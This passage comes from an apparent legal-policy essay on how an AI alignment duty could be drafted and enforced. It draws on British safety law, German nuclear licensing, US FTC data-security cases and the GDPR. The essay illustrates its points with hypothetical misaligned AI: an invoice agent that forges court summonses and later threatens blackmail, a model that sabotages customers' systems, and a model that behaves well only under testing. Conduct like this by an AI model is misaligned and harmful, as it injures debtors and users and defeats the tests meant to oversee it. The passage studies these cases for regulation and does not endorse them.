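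In *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales* (2010), the High Court of Australia quashed the convictions. The state's law, like Britain's, made the employer prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. The judges held that the charge must therefore name the measure the employer should have taken, because an employer can show that fencing off a slope would have been far too expensive but cannot rule out every conceivable precaution. The High Court also relied on the state law's reference to "the act or omission" that constituted the offence, so the decision does not prove that *Chargot* is wrong about the British Act.

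The two approaches would often lead to the same result, since a British prosecutor will usually tell the jury what the employer should have done. They differ when the prosecutor cannot name a precaution that would have worked, a problem that is common in AI alignment though rare on a farm.

### Approved codes, notices and convictions

The British regulator can make the duty more specific by approving codes of practice. Under section 17 of the Act, failing to follow a code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecution proves that an employer did not follow a relevant provision, the court must treat a breach of the duty as proved on that point, unless the employer shows that it complied in some other way. Suppose a code provided for yearly servicing of the valves that limit bathwater temperature in care homes. A home that never serviced its valves could still win by showing that it had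 installed sensors that shut off water above a safe temperature.

Unlike section 17, an EU harmonised standard gives a legal advantage to companies that follow it. The British approach suits a field in which regulators know some precautions that every firm should take but not the full set that would be enough. An approved code for AI could, for example, require outside testing before release. A developer that skipped the tests would have to show that it had found the same dangers by other means.

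Inspectors also enforce the Act without going to court first. An improvement notice requires an employer to correct a breach by a set date, and a prohibition notice stops an activity that could cause serious injury. The employer can appeal to a tribunal. HSE issued about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices in 2024–25, nearly 18 notices for every prosecution it completed.

| Year | Prosecutions or convictions |
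|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 672 convictions |
| 2018–19 | 361 convictions |
| 2024–25 | 246 prosecutions, 96% ending in conviction |
| 2025–26 | 250 prosecutions, 88% ending in conviction |

The earlier figures come from the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*. HSE suggested at the time that defence lawyers were contesting more cases over sentencing and that an unusual number of its inspectors were still in training. The latest figures come from *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a note by the law firm Gordons that also reports £34.5 million in fines, or roughly £157,000 per conviction.

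An open-ended duty with a reversed burden of proof can produce convictions. But HSE chooses which cases to prosecute, and it can pick those where an obvious precaution was missing. A high conviction rate therefore does not show that the duty would work as well where experts disagree about which precautions are needed.

### The example duty redrafted

The simplest redraft would add the British phrase to the example duty, so that a developer had to ensure "so far as is reasonably practicable" that its model was aligned. This would excuse developers from doing the impossible. But the prosecution would still have to prove that the model was not aligned with human intent and human values, and the two sides would again argue about what those words mean.

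It would be better to copy the British offence more closely and make it about exposing people to risk:

"A developer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its AI model does not expose anyone to a risk of serious harm by acting against its users' instructions or the law. In any proceedings, the developer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more."

This version of the duty works fairly well for the car with failing brakes. A model that writes the dishonest advertisement exposes a buyer to serious harm by helping to break the law. A model that refuses goes against its user's instructions but doesn't put anyone in danger, so the developer is not in breach. Flattery and rude replies mostly fall outside the duty, which some people would regret.

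The invoice agent is also a fairly easy case. If a forged summons frightened a debtor into handing over their savings, the prosecution could use the summons itself to prove the exposure to risk, much as it used the gate in *EGS*. Nobody would have to work out why the model forged it. The developer would then have to explain why it had not, for instance, held back any document that appeared to come from a court until a person had checked it. Such a filter is cheap, and the agent had no legitimate reason to issue a summons, so the defence would probably fail.

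One objection is that the redraft copies the wrong part of the Act. An AI developer is more like a manufacturer of factory machinery than an employer, and section 6 of the Act covers manufacturers separately. Lord Hope said in *Chargot* that sections 4 to 6 set out more particular measures, and that a prosecutor relying on them must identify how the defendant fell short. A legislature could reply that a developer knows far more about its systems than its regulator does, just as an employer knows far more about its factory than an inspector does. But the same is true of a manufacturer, and the Act's duties on manufacturers are still less strict.

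### When nobody can do the sum

A hypothetical developer has a new model that might sabotage the computer systems of the companies that use it. Experts put the chance at anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, and the damage at £10 billion. The developer could spend £50 million on further alignment training, which might halve the risk.

If the higher estimate is right, the expected loss is £100 million, and halving it is worth £50 million. The training costs the same amount, so the developer must do it. If the lower estimate is right, the benefit is £500 and the cost is 100,000 times greater. No plausible disproportion factor would then require the training. The training might also achieve nothing, or only teach the model to behave well during tests, and its benefit would then be zero whatever the level of risk. A court would have neither of the two quantities it must weigh under *Edwards*.

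Scientific uncertainty would then count against whichever side has the burden of proof. Before any sabotage occurs, the prosecution must identify the risk and prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is more than fanciful. A credible expert who puts it at 1 in 10 million may be enough for an acquittal. After an act of sabotage, the exposure to risk is obvious, and the developer must prove that the extra training was not reasonably practicable. It can't do that, because nobody knows whether the training would have worked.

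The prospect of a conviction might make developers more careful, though O'Keefe and colleagues' doubts about penalties after the event apply here too. If the courts followed *Kirk* instead, the prosecutor would have to name the missing precaution even after the disaster. A charge of failing to spend £50 million on further training would be specific enough, but the developer's experts could reply that the money would have been wasted.

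The developer would also have a better argument against the reversed burden than Davies had. The court in *Davies* relied partly on the relevant facts being within the defendant's knowledge. A plant hire firm can find out whether a second worker could have guided the digger. An AI developer knows what it did, but it may have no better idea than the prosecutor whether doing more would have helped. With a prison sentence at stake, a court could well decide that *Davies* does not apply.

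Prosecutors would do better to rely on precautions that do not require anyone to understand alignment. The developer could have restricted which systems the model could change, required a person to approve risky actions, or delayed the release. Prosecutors can check records to see whether a model had permission to delete a customer's backups, and withholding that permission limits the damage even if the model is misaligned. The developer mostly loses sales and convenience by taking these precautions, and a court can estimate those losses. A British-style duty would therefore probably do more to restrict what models are allowed to do than to make them aligned.

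## Duties to meet the state of the art

Under a duty to meet the "state of the art", a court compares a developer's precautions with the best ones known at the time. Nobody has to estimate the chance of a disaster or the cost of preventing it. What the duty requires changes as knowledge advances, even if the statute stays the same, so a precaution that satisfied the law in January may fall short in December.

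Legislators use duties to meet the state of the art where technology changes faster than they can amend a law, since a law that named a particular technology would soon be out of date. Schmitz notes in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that EU laws on machinery, radio equipment and medical devices all use the phrase without giving it a standard definition. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, thinks that no general and conclusive description of the state of the art is possible. The best-known attempt to explain what these duties require came from a dispute about a nuclear reactor.

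### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972, German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a reactor near the town of Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, which produces plutonium as it runs. The Atomic Energy Act allowed them to license a reactor only if the operator took "every necessary precaution" against damage, judged by the current state of science and technology.

The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court dismissed the claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster thought that parliament should have written more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. In August 1977, according to the abstract of *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, it found the clause unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed fast breeders. It referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which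 had to consider whether parliament had left officials a decision it should have made itself and whether the wording was too indefinite.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court rejected both. It agreed that only parliament may decide whether the country should use nuclear power, because the decision deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But parliament had made that decision by passing the Act, which also covered fast breeders. Parliament did not have to work out all the consequences in advance, since Kalkar was only a prototype. If the feared dangers became more likely, it would have a duty to act.

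The judges held that how precisely a law must be worded depends on its subject and on how intensively it regulates. They thought rigid safety rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of the public, a "regression at the expense of safety". An open clause gave citizens "dynamic protection" because it required officials to adjust their demands as knowledge grew. The judges accepted some legal uncertainty because Parliament's alternatives were impractical rules or no rules at all.

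The clause did not demand absolute safety either. Officials could license a reactor even if nobody could rule out an accident with certainty, but the probability had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be. *Constitution and Laws*, a page by the German environment ministry (BMUV), quotes the court's test that a licence requires that science and technology can "practically" rule out the hazard. All citizens have to bear the remaining uncertainty.

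A regulator defending an open-ended alignment duty could rely on much of this reasoning. However, the German clause was indefinite mainly about means. Everybody knew what a reactor accident was, and the dispute was about how much precaution the law demanded. "Aligned with human values" is indefinite about the end as well, and technical progress will not settle whose values count. The German clause was also a condition for getting a licence, and a court might want clearer wording before it let an authority fine somebody for breaching a duty.

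### Three levels of knowledge

The judges compared three phrases a legislature can use to tie a duty to technical knowledge. "State of the art" usually corresponds to the middle one.

| Phrase in the law | What officials have to find out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | The law lags behind new technology |
| State of technology | Which advanced methods are available, even if few firms use them | Officials have to take sides in disputes between engineers |
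| State of science and technology | Which precautions the latest research considers necessary, even if nobody can build them yet | Officials have to judge unsettled science |

Suppose researchers publish a method for detecting, from a model's internal activity, when the model is lying. The method then belongs to the state of science and technology. It becomes part of the state of technology when a company starts selling a tool that works, and a generally accepted rule once most developers use the tool. Schmitz takes this sequence from TeleTrust, a German IT security association, and warns that the boundaries between the stages can be hard to find. An official applying the generally accepted rules could survey developers about the tool. If the standard were the state of technology, the official would have to decide whether the tool works, with experts giving evidence on both sides.

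BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion published by Switzerland's environment office, describes the same three types of clause in Swiss and EU law. It limits the state of technology to methods that firms can use on economically acceptable terms. According to Schmitz, whether the terms are acceptable does not depend on what a particular firm can afford, though many laws separately allow firms to weigh cost against risk. A small AI developer could not excuse itself by showing that it lacked the money to comply, unless the statute allowed that excuse.

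German courts later explained how officials should handle scientific disagreement at the strictest level. According to *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums* (Roller 2002), a legal opinion on nuclear precautions, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in a case about a reactor planned at Wyhl that the authority must consider every scientifically defensible view, including purely theoretical calculations, and not simply adopt the prevailing opinion. It need not follow each isolated opinion, but it must also consider possible harm where scientists can neither confirm nor rule out the causal link. Roller adds that the authority must start from the safer assumption where uncertainty remains.

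Applying this standard was difficult even for reactors. One court thought the Wyhl plant needed protection against a bursting pressure vessel. A higher court heard evidence and concluded that a catastrophic failure of the vessel could practically be ruled out on scientific grounds. The Federal Administrative Court gave the licensing authority a margin of judgment on such questions, so that judges would not have to redo its scientific assessment. An AI regulator would need similar latitude, and enough scientists to make sound assessments.

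Only the strictest of the three levels may require officials to refuse a licence because the necessary precaution does not exist yet. This matters a great deal for alignment. Roller doubts that the three levels make much difference in practice, which is plausible for the two lower ones, since the border between them is so unclear.

### When a whole industry lags behind

American judges drew a similar distinction between common and adequate practice without any special wording in a statute. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the tugs' only radios were the crews' own sets, which were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, at least three of them after receiving a forecast.

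In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though only one company on the coast did so. Judge Learned Hand wrote that following common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He concluded that an industry cannot set its own standard and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

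The facts made the court's decision easier. Hand pointed out that some tugs had radios and others did not, so the trade had no settled custom. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sought shelter if he had heard a forecast like the one he missed. The court could therefore name the missing precaution and show that it would have worked. An AI regulator could use the same argument against a developer that let its agents delete customers' files without making backups, even if its competitors did the same. The regulator would have much more trouble arguing that the whole industry should have used a better method of alignment training if nobody had invented one.

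European product liability law also holds producers to more than their industry's usual practice. Under a 1985 directive, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, but has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went into circulation. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, the Court of Justice interpreted this as the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not just what the producer's own industry knew. An AI developer would therefore have to take account of published work from any field, but probably not of a competitor's secret experiments.

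The defence would help developers less with misalignment than they might hope, because it covers only defects that no available test could have revealed. If a developer's tests show that its model sometimes sabotages work, the developer cannot defend itself by proving that nobody knew how to stop this.

A new directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the defence but also counts knowledge that emerges while the product is still within the manufacturer's control, which can include the ability to supply updates. A developer that keeps running and updating its model therefore cannot rely only on the scientific knowledge available on the day of release.

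### Three definitions in the EU's AI code

The code of practice that spells out the AI Act's duties on systemic risk uses three related terms. The European Commission published these definitions in the code's glossary:

| Term | Meaning in the code |
|---|---|
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative |
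| Best practice | What providers of the most capable models accept as the best methods at a given time |
| State of the art | The forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |

Like Germany's generally accepted rules, "best practice" depends on practitioners' opinions, but here those practitioners are the few companies that owe the duty. If ten developers all regard a weak test as the best one available, it is best practice by definition. Hand refused to let the tug owners set their own legal standard in roughly this way.

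The code's first recital states that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer must also record why it chose a method and show its reasons to the AI Office on request. If only two of ten developers monitor their agents' actions in real time, officials can ask the other eight why they do not.

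But developers strongly influence the state of the art. They do much of the leading research on alignment, on models that outsiders cannot fully examine, and they decide what to publish. A developer that publishes a better safety method may raise the legal requirement for itself as well as its competitors, so it has a reason not to publish an expensive one. Schmitz describes a related problem in cybersecurity, where industry associations propose standards for official approval and favour what they already consider best practice.

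University researchers and government institutes can reduce this influence by publishing better methods. Competition may help too, since a company that is ahead on safety would like its rivals to bear the same costs. But there are so few developers that an official who thinks all of them have fallen behind will have little evidence from practice. In the tug case, one company had radios and several captains had used the forecasts. The AI Office might have only a research paper to rely on, while ten companies insist that the method does not work on their models.

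### When the best method is not good enough

Even if regulators solved that problem and always knew the best existing method, a developer could meet the state of the art and still have a misaligned model. Suppose a model sabotages one in every 1,000 tasks before any alignment training, and the best training method, applied correctly, reduces this to one in 50,000. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it sabotages about 200 of them, compared with 10,000 without the training.

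A duty to meet the state of the art requires the best available method, so it protects people well only if that method is good enough. A working radio would probably have saved the barges, but there may be no comparably effective method for alignment. The code's sixth recital says that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". The figure of one in 50,000 might also be far too low if the model could distinguish the tests from real use.

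The definition of "appropriate" partly addresses the problem by requiring a measure to be suitable for reducing the risk. A developer therefore cannot defend a useless safeguard by showing that nobody has a better one. But the developer still sets its own limit on acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model.

### Refusing permission until a precaution exists

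For the strictest level in *Kalkar*, Roller quotes the Constitutional Court's rule that an operator must take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest scientific findings. If these are not yet technically possible, the authority may not grant the licence. The law can therefore require precautions that are not yet feasible.

A duty to meet the state of the art merges the question of which precautions a model needs with the question of which ones exist. Applied to AI, this approach would separate them. An authority might decide that a model able to run a national power grid needs a reliable check for hidden sabotage. If no such check existed, the developer could not release the model for that use, however good its other precautions were. Scientific uncertainty would then delay the release instead of causing a prosecution to fail, and developers would have a strong reason to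 fund the missing research.

It is hard to decide what is necessary. Reactor engineers could calculate how often a pump or valve would fail and add up the results, though they argued about the figures. Nobody can yet do this for misalignment with comparable confidence, so an authority would struggle to say when scientists had "practically" ruled out sabotage. If it considered every defensible view and started from the safer assumption, as German nuclear authorities must, it might never license a very capable model. Some experts would welcome that, but the authority would then be deciding whether society should have such models at all. Under the reasoning in *Kalkar*, parliament has to make that kind of decision, and the example duty does not settle it.

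An authority can also refuse permission after a developer has already spent heavily. The builders at Kalkar finished their reactor, in a project that cost about 7 billion Deutschmarks, but it never went into operation. Its backers abandoned it in 1991 amid safety and political concerns. An AI developer would want to know which precautions the authority considered necessary before starting an expensive training run. The authority might not be able to say, because nobody can fully predict a model's capabilities before training it.

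## "Reasonable security" in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, usually judges a company's data security after hackers have stolen something, whereas a nuclear licensing authority has to decide which precautions are necessary before a plant opens. The FTC based the duty of "reasonable security" on a ban on unfair business practices that does not mention computers. Companies have challenged both the duty and the FTC's orders enforcing it as too vague, and anyone drafting an alignment duty can learn from those challenges.

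### From "unfair" to "reasonable security"

*LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, recounts the history of the ban. In 1914 Congress prohibited "unfair methods of competition" and deliberately left the FTC to work out what that meant case by case. In 1938 Congress extended the ban to "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so that it protected consumers as well as competitors. From 1964 the FTC also considered whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, or unscrupulous", and in 1978 it relied on this to try to ban all advertising aimed at children. Congress reacted by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days.

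The FTC dropped the morality factor in 1980. Congress later wrote the FTC's definition of injury into the statute, so a practice can now be unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

This history is a reason for caution about asking a regulator to enforce "human values". The FTC once had a roughly similar moral test, but it nearly lost its budget for using it and replaced it with a test based on injury.

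Poor data security fits the three conditions fairly well. Suppose a shop keeps 100,000 customers' card numbers unencrypted. If thieves have a 5% chance of stealing them each year and would take $100 from each customer, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. Encryption would cost the shop $20,000. Customers cannot protect themselves because they cannot see how the shop stores their data, and the only benefit of leaving it unencrypted is the $20,000 saved.

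The FTC began bringing such cases in 2005. In most of them, it drafted a complaint and the company accepted an order without admitting wrongdoing. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, found that more than fifteen years of enforcing privacy promises had produced "no meaningful body of judicial decisions", because nearly every case had settled. But companies studied the settlements to decide what to do, much as lawyers study judgments.

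The available figures are rough. In *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), the law firm Wiley put the number of FTC data security actions at more than 50 by August 2015, including actions over both unfair practices and deception, such as breaking a promise in a privacy policy. The FTC had issued only four or five complaints about unfair security before April 2008. These figures show that an open-ended duty can produce a steady supply of orders, but not how often the FTC would have won in court. A company may settle a weak case because a trial would cost more than complying with the order, and no judge then has reason to examine the duty or the order's wording. The few cases that companies fought are therefore much better evidence.

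### Wyndham and the missing firewalls

Wyndham, a hotel company, licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and ran a network that connected their computers to its data centre in Phoenix. In April 2008, hackers broke into one hotel's system and guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They broke in again in March 2009 and late that year. According to the FTC, they took card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. In at least one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", after the system's developer.

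Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it which security measures the law required. It claimed a right to know this with "ascertainable certainty", a strict test that courts apply when an agency asks them to defer to its interpretation of the law. But Wyndham had also insisted seven times that the FTC had no interpretation deserving deference. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit held Wyndham to that position. The court would interpret the statute itself, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. A civil law regulating business meets this less strict test unless it is so vague that it is "no rule or standard at all".

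The court thought the three conditions were "far from precise" but clear enough. They require a company to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security. Some cases would be close, but Wyndham's was not, because the FTC accused it of having no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one, and of leaving some customer files entirely unencrypted. The judges wrote that after the second attack it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could find such security inadequate.

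Wyndham could also have consulted the FTC's publications. A 2007 guidebook recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches. A 2006 complaint against CardSystems listed security failures that closely matched Wyndham's. But the judges agreed with Wyndham that the settlement orders were "of little use" as guidance, since they contained no admission of liability and dealt with what a company must do in future. This qualifies Solove and Hartzog's picture of settlements as a kind of case law. Complaints were more useful because they described what had gone wrong.

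The Third Circuit was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it took the FTC's allegations as true and did not rule on whether Wyndham's security was unfair. But its reasoning would help an AI regulator that had published a guidebook and then sued a developer for taking no precautions. It would help less if the statute only required models to be "aligned", because a court could not tell from that word which factors to weigh against each other.

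### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The program made the manager's documents folder available to other LimeWire users. One file in the folder contained the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people.

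A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its help, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused, and the file reached the FTC the following year. An administrative law judge at the FTC dismissed the agency's complaint because it had not proved that anybody had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016, holding that the disclosure itself harmed people's privacy and that exposing the file was likely to cause substantial injury. An alignment regulator could expect the same dispute over a model that had shown a dangerous tendency but had not yet hurt anyone.

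The commissioners ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to its size and activities. The order was to last at least twenty years. LabMD had already stopped operating, but it asked the Eleventh Circuit to set the order aside.

The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's careless security had been an unfair practice. It thought that an unfair practice must violate a well-established legal policy, and found such a policy in the ordinary law of negligence. But it held that the order was unenforceable because the order did not require LabMD to stop or perform any specific act.

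To explain why, the Eleventh Circuit imagined the FTC going to court to accuse LabMD of disobeying its order. The FTC says that LabMD's security programme lacks some measure, "x", and an expert testifies that every reasonable programme includes it. LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. Contempt of court requires "clear and convincing" proof, which the FTC cannot supply. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, until the court was in effect helping to manage the company.

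Judges routinely choose between disagreeing experts in negligence cases, where the judge or jury is applying the general duty for the first time. A company accused of breaking an order, by contrast, faces punishment for disobeying a command, so the command ought to have told it what to do. In 2018, the penalty could be as high as $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one.

The court suggested that the FTC could have obtained an "easily enforceable" order by complaining only about LimeWire and requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. Such an order would have been clear, but LabMD could have obeyed it while leaving its passwords unchanged for years. The FTC had also accused LabMD of poor training, outdated operating systems and giving employees access to data they did not need. A longer list of specific commands could have covered these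 failures too.

### M.D. Anderson and the three lost devices

A regulator can also lose under a detailed rule if the rule requires less than the regulator wanted. In 2012, a thief stole an unencrypted laptop from a faculty member at M.D. Anderson, a cancer centre at the University of Texas, and a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive on the way home. A visiting researcher lost another in 2013. The three devices held health information on roughly 35,000 people. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces federal rules on medical privacy, imposed penalties of $4,348,000.

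In *M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Fifth Circuit considered an HHS rule that required the centre to "implement a mechanism" for encrypting patient data. The centre had told employees to encrypt portable devices, given them a tool for doing so and trained them to use it. HHS replied that three devices were still unencrypted. The court held that the rule required only "a mechanism", not "bulletproof" protection. The judges reasoned that, on HHS's reading, an organisation that encrypted a million drives to a military standard but accidentally missed three would have broken the rule.

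The court gave three more reasons for cancelling the penalties, each sufficient by itself:

- A second rule prohibited the "disclosure" of patient data. This meant actively giving information to someone outside the organisation, and HHS could not prove that any outsider had received it.
- HHS had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. It gave no good reason for treating the two differently.
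- Congress had capped penalties for this level of fault at $100,000 a year for each requirement, but HHS had applied a cap of $1.5 million. Its penalties covered three years under one rule and two under the other, so the most it could have charged was $500,000. HHS had already conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000.

If an alignment law required developers to "implement a process for aligning" their models, a developer with a poor process could rely on this decision. A drafter who wants the process to work has to specify how well it must work, which brings back the difficulty of measuring alignment. The comparison with Cedars-Sinai also means that if every developer's model misbehaves sometimes, a regulator that penalises only one of them will have to explain its choice.

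### How FTC orders changed

Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, thought the LabMD decision cast doubt on whether the FTC could enforce its existing settlement orders. In January 2020, Andrew Smith, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, announced new terms for such orders in *New and improved FTC data security orders*. The law firm Alston & Bird thought LabMD had probably influenced them. The FTC had already used the new terms in 2019 against companies including the credit bureau Equifax and the router maker D-Link, according to Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection*.

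The new orders still require a general security programme, but they add specific safeguards against the failures described in the complaint. They also make outside inspections stricter. Under the old orders, an inspector explained why a company's safeguards were appropriate and certified that they worked. *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, explains that inspectors must now also look for gaps, and that companies must not mislead them. The FTC can demand the inspectors' documents and replace an inspector who does a poor job. A senior manager must certify every year that the company has complied.

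The FTC's 2026 order against Illuminate Education shows how detailed these terms have become. Illuminate sells software that schools use to track pupils' grades, disabilities and family circumstances. According to the FTC, a hacker accessed data on 10.1 million students almost two years after a supplier had warned Illuminate about weaknesses in its network. The FTC's account of its complaint in the Federal Register (2025) lists seven failures, most of which correspond to specific terms in the final order, *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.* (2026).

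| Alleged failure | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Storing student data without encryption | Encrypt databases designed to hold it, and data sent over external networks |
| Poor control over who could see data | Login with a second proof of identity that resists phishing, not a phone call or text message; end access within 30 days when someone no longer needs it |
| Poor monitoring for weaknesses | Scan the network every four months and hire or assign people to try to break in every year |
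| No full plan for responding to incidents until November 2022 | Keep a written plan and update it as systems change |
| No policy for deleting old data until March 2022 | Delete unneeded data within 90 days and publish a schedule for deleting the rest |

Illuminate must also report certain breaches to the FTC within 14 days of notifying another government body. An outside inspector must assess the company's programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The order lasts ten years.

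If Illuminate misses a scan, the FTC can prove it from the dates. But the order also requires "properly configured" firewalls and "strong" passwords, and experts could disagree about both. Public comments made one requirement broader and less exact. The proposed order required Illuminate to delete data it was not keeping in connection with its services. After objections from EPIC and others, the final order allows it to collect and keep only what is "reasonably necessary" for those services, unless customers or the law require more. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) welcomed the change, which probably protects students better but gives Illuminate more to argue about.

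Illuminate agreed to the order without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested whether it is specific enough. In *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, Sperry (2020) objected that the new style of order addressed only a small part of the criticism of the FTC's approach. Better orders do little to help a company that has never received one and still has to work out what "reasonable" means.

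### Why an order has to be clearer than the duty

Together, Wyndham and LabMD suggest that a court may accept a vague duty and still refuse to enforce a vague order. The evidence is limited, since different courts decided the two cases and the LabMD judges only assumed that the duty was valid. But the distinction makes sense, because a legislature has to write for companies and accidents it cannot foresee. A regulator drafting an order has already investigated one company and knows what went wrong, so it has much less excuse for being vague.

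The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the practice breaks a specific FTC rule or an earlier order. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys. A legislature could let an alignment regulator impose fines for a first offence, but the regulator would still need orders to make a developer change its model.

### An order for the invoice agent

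Suppose a court has found that the developer of the invoice agent breached the example duty when the agent forged court summonses. The investigation showed that the agent could send documents without anyone checking them. The developer had never tested it on debtors who refused to pay, and deleted its logs after a week.

An order to "maintain a programme reasonably designed to keep the agent aligned with human intent and human values" would fail for the same reason as LabMD's. The regulator might later complain that the developer did not monitor the model's internal activity, and two experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed that. The following order would have a much better chance:

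In this order, a "false official document" is one presented as coming from a court, police force or government body that did not issue it.

1. The agent must not send any document that names a court, police force or government body until an employee has approved that document. The developer must record who approved it and when.
2. Within 30 days, the developer must write to everyone who, according to its own or its customers' records, received a forged summons, and tell them that no court issued it.
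3. The developer must keep a complete log of the agent's messages and actions for two years, and give it to the regulator within 10 days of a written request.
4. Before the developer releases a new version, an independent tester must run it through 5,000 simulated cases, including at least 2,000 in which the debtor refuses to pay. The developer must not release a version that produces a false official document in any of them.
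5. The developer must report any false official document that the agent sends within 14 days of discovering it.
6. This order ends after three years unless the court extends it."

The first term prohibits an outcome. If it required only "a mechanism" for checking documents, the developer could install one, let it fail and cite M.D. Anderson. The term also covers some harmless letters, such as one that correctly mentions a court judgment. But approving those takes little effort and avoids arguments about which letters are threatening.

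The fourth term offers less protection than it appears to, because an agent that forges a document once in 50,000 cases would pass a test of 5,000 cases about 90% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep checking documents even after a new version passes.

If the agent later sent 200 unapproved letters that named a court, the regulator could prove the violations from the letters and the approval records, without any testimony about alignment. At the maximum penalty per violation in the LabMD case, the violations could cost the developer about $8.3 million.

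But if the agent stopped forging documents and began threatening to send debtors' private photographs to their employers, it would not violate any of the six terms. The regulator would have to bring a new case under the example duty or ask the court to change the order. The Eleventh Circuit said that changing an order requires notice and a chance for the company to respond, so the regulator could not use a contempt hearing to read a ban on blackmail into the existing order.

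The order works because a person can check documents before the agent sends them. If a general-purpose model occasionally sabotaged its users' work in ways nobody could predict, the regulator might have to order the developer to withdraw the whole model. That order would be specific enough, but a court might find it disproportionate.

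## "Appropriate measures" under European data protection law

An American regulator that accuses a company of poor data security normally has to show how the security was inadequate. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate" measures and also makes them responsible for showing that they have done so. An alignment duty could copy this approach, which is attractive because developers hold most of the evidence about their models.

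### What makes a measure appropriate

Article 5 of the GDPR requires "appropriate security" for personal data, and its second paragraph requires the organisation in charge of the data to demonstrate compliance. Article 24 extends this to technical and organisational measures in general, which organisations must update where necessary. Article 32 requires organisations choosing security measures to consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. It gives encryption and regular testing as examples, but only "as appropriate", so a hairdresser's appointment book needs much less protection than a hospital's records.

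Like the example duty, Article 32 uses the verb "ensure", but it requires an organisation to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", which makes it a duty of conduct. In *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner*, Lord Justice Warby described a similar duty in an older British law as one to "take proportionate steps to guard against risk, not to guarantee a particular outcome" (quoted in Peykova, 2026).

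*Penalty Notice* (2020), issued to British Airways by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, sets out the maximum fines. A company can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 5, and up to €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 32. The same lapse can breach both articles, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €400 million if the authority relies on Article 5, or €200 million if it relies only on Article 32.

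### The hacked tax agency

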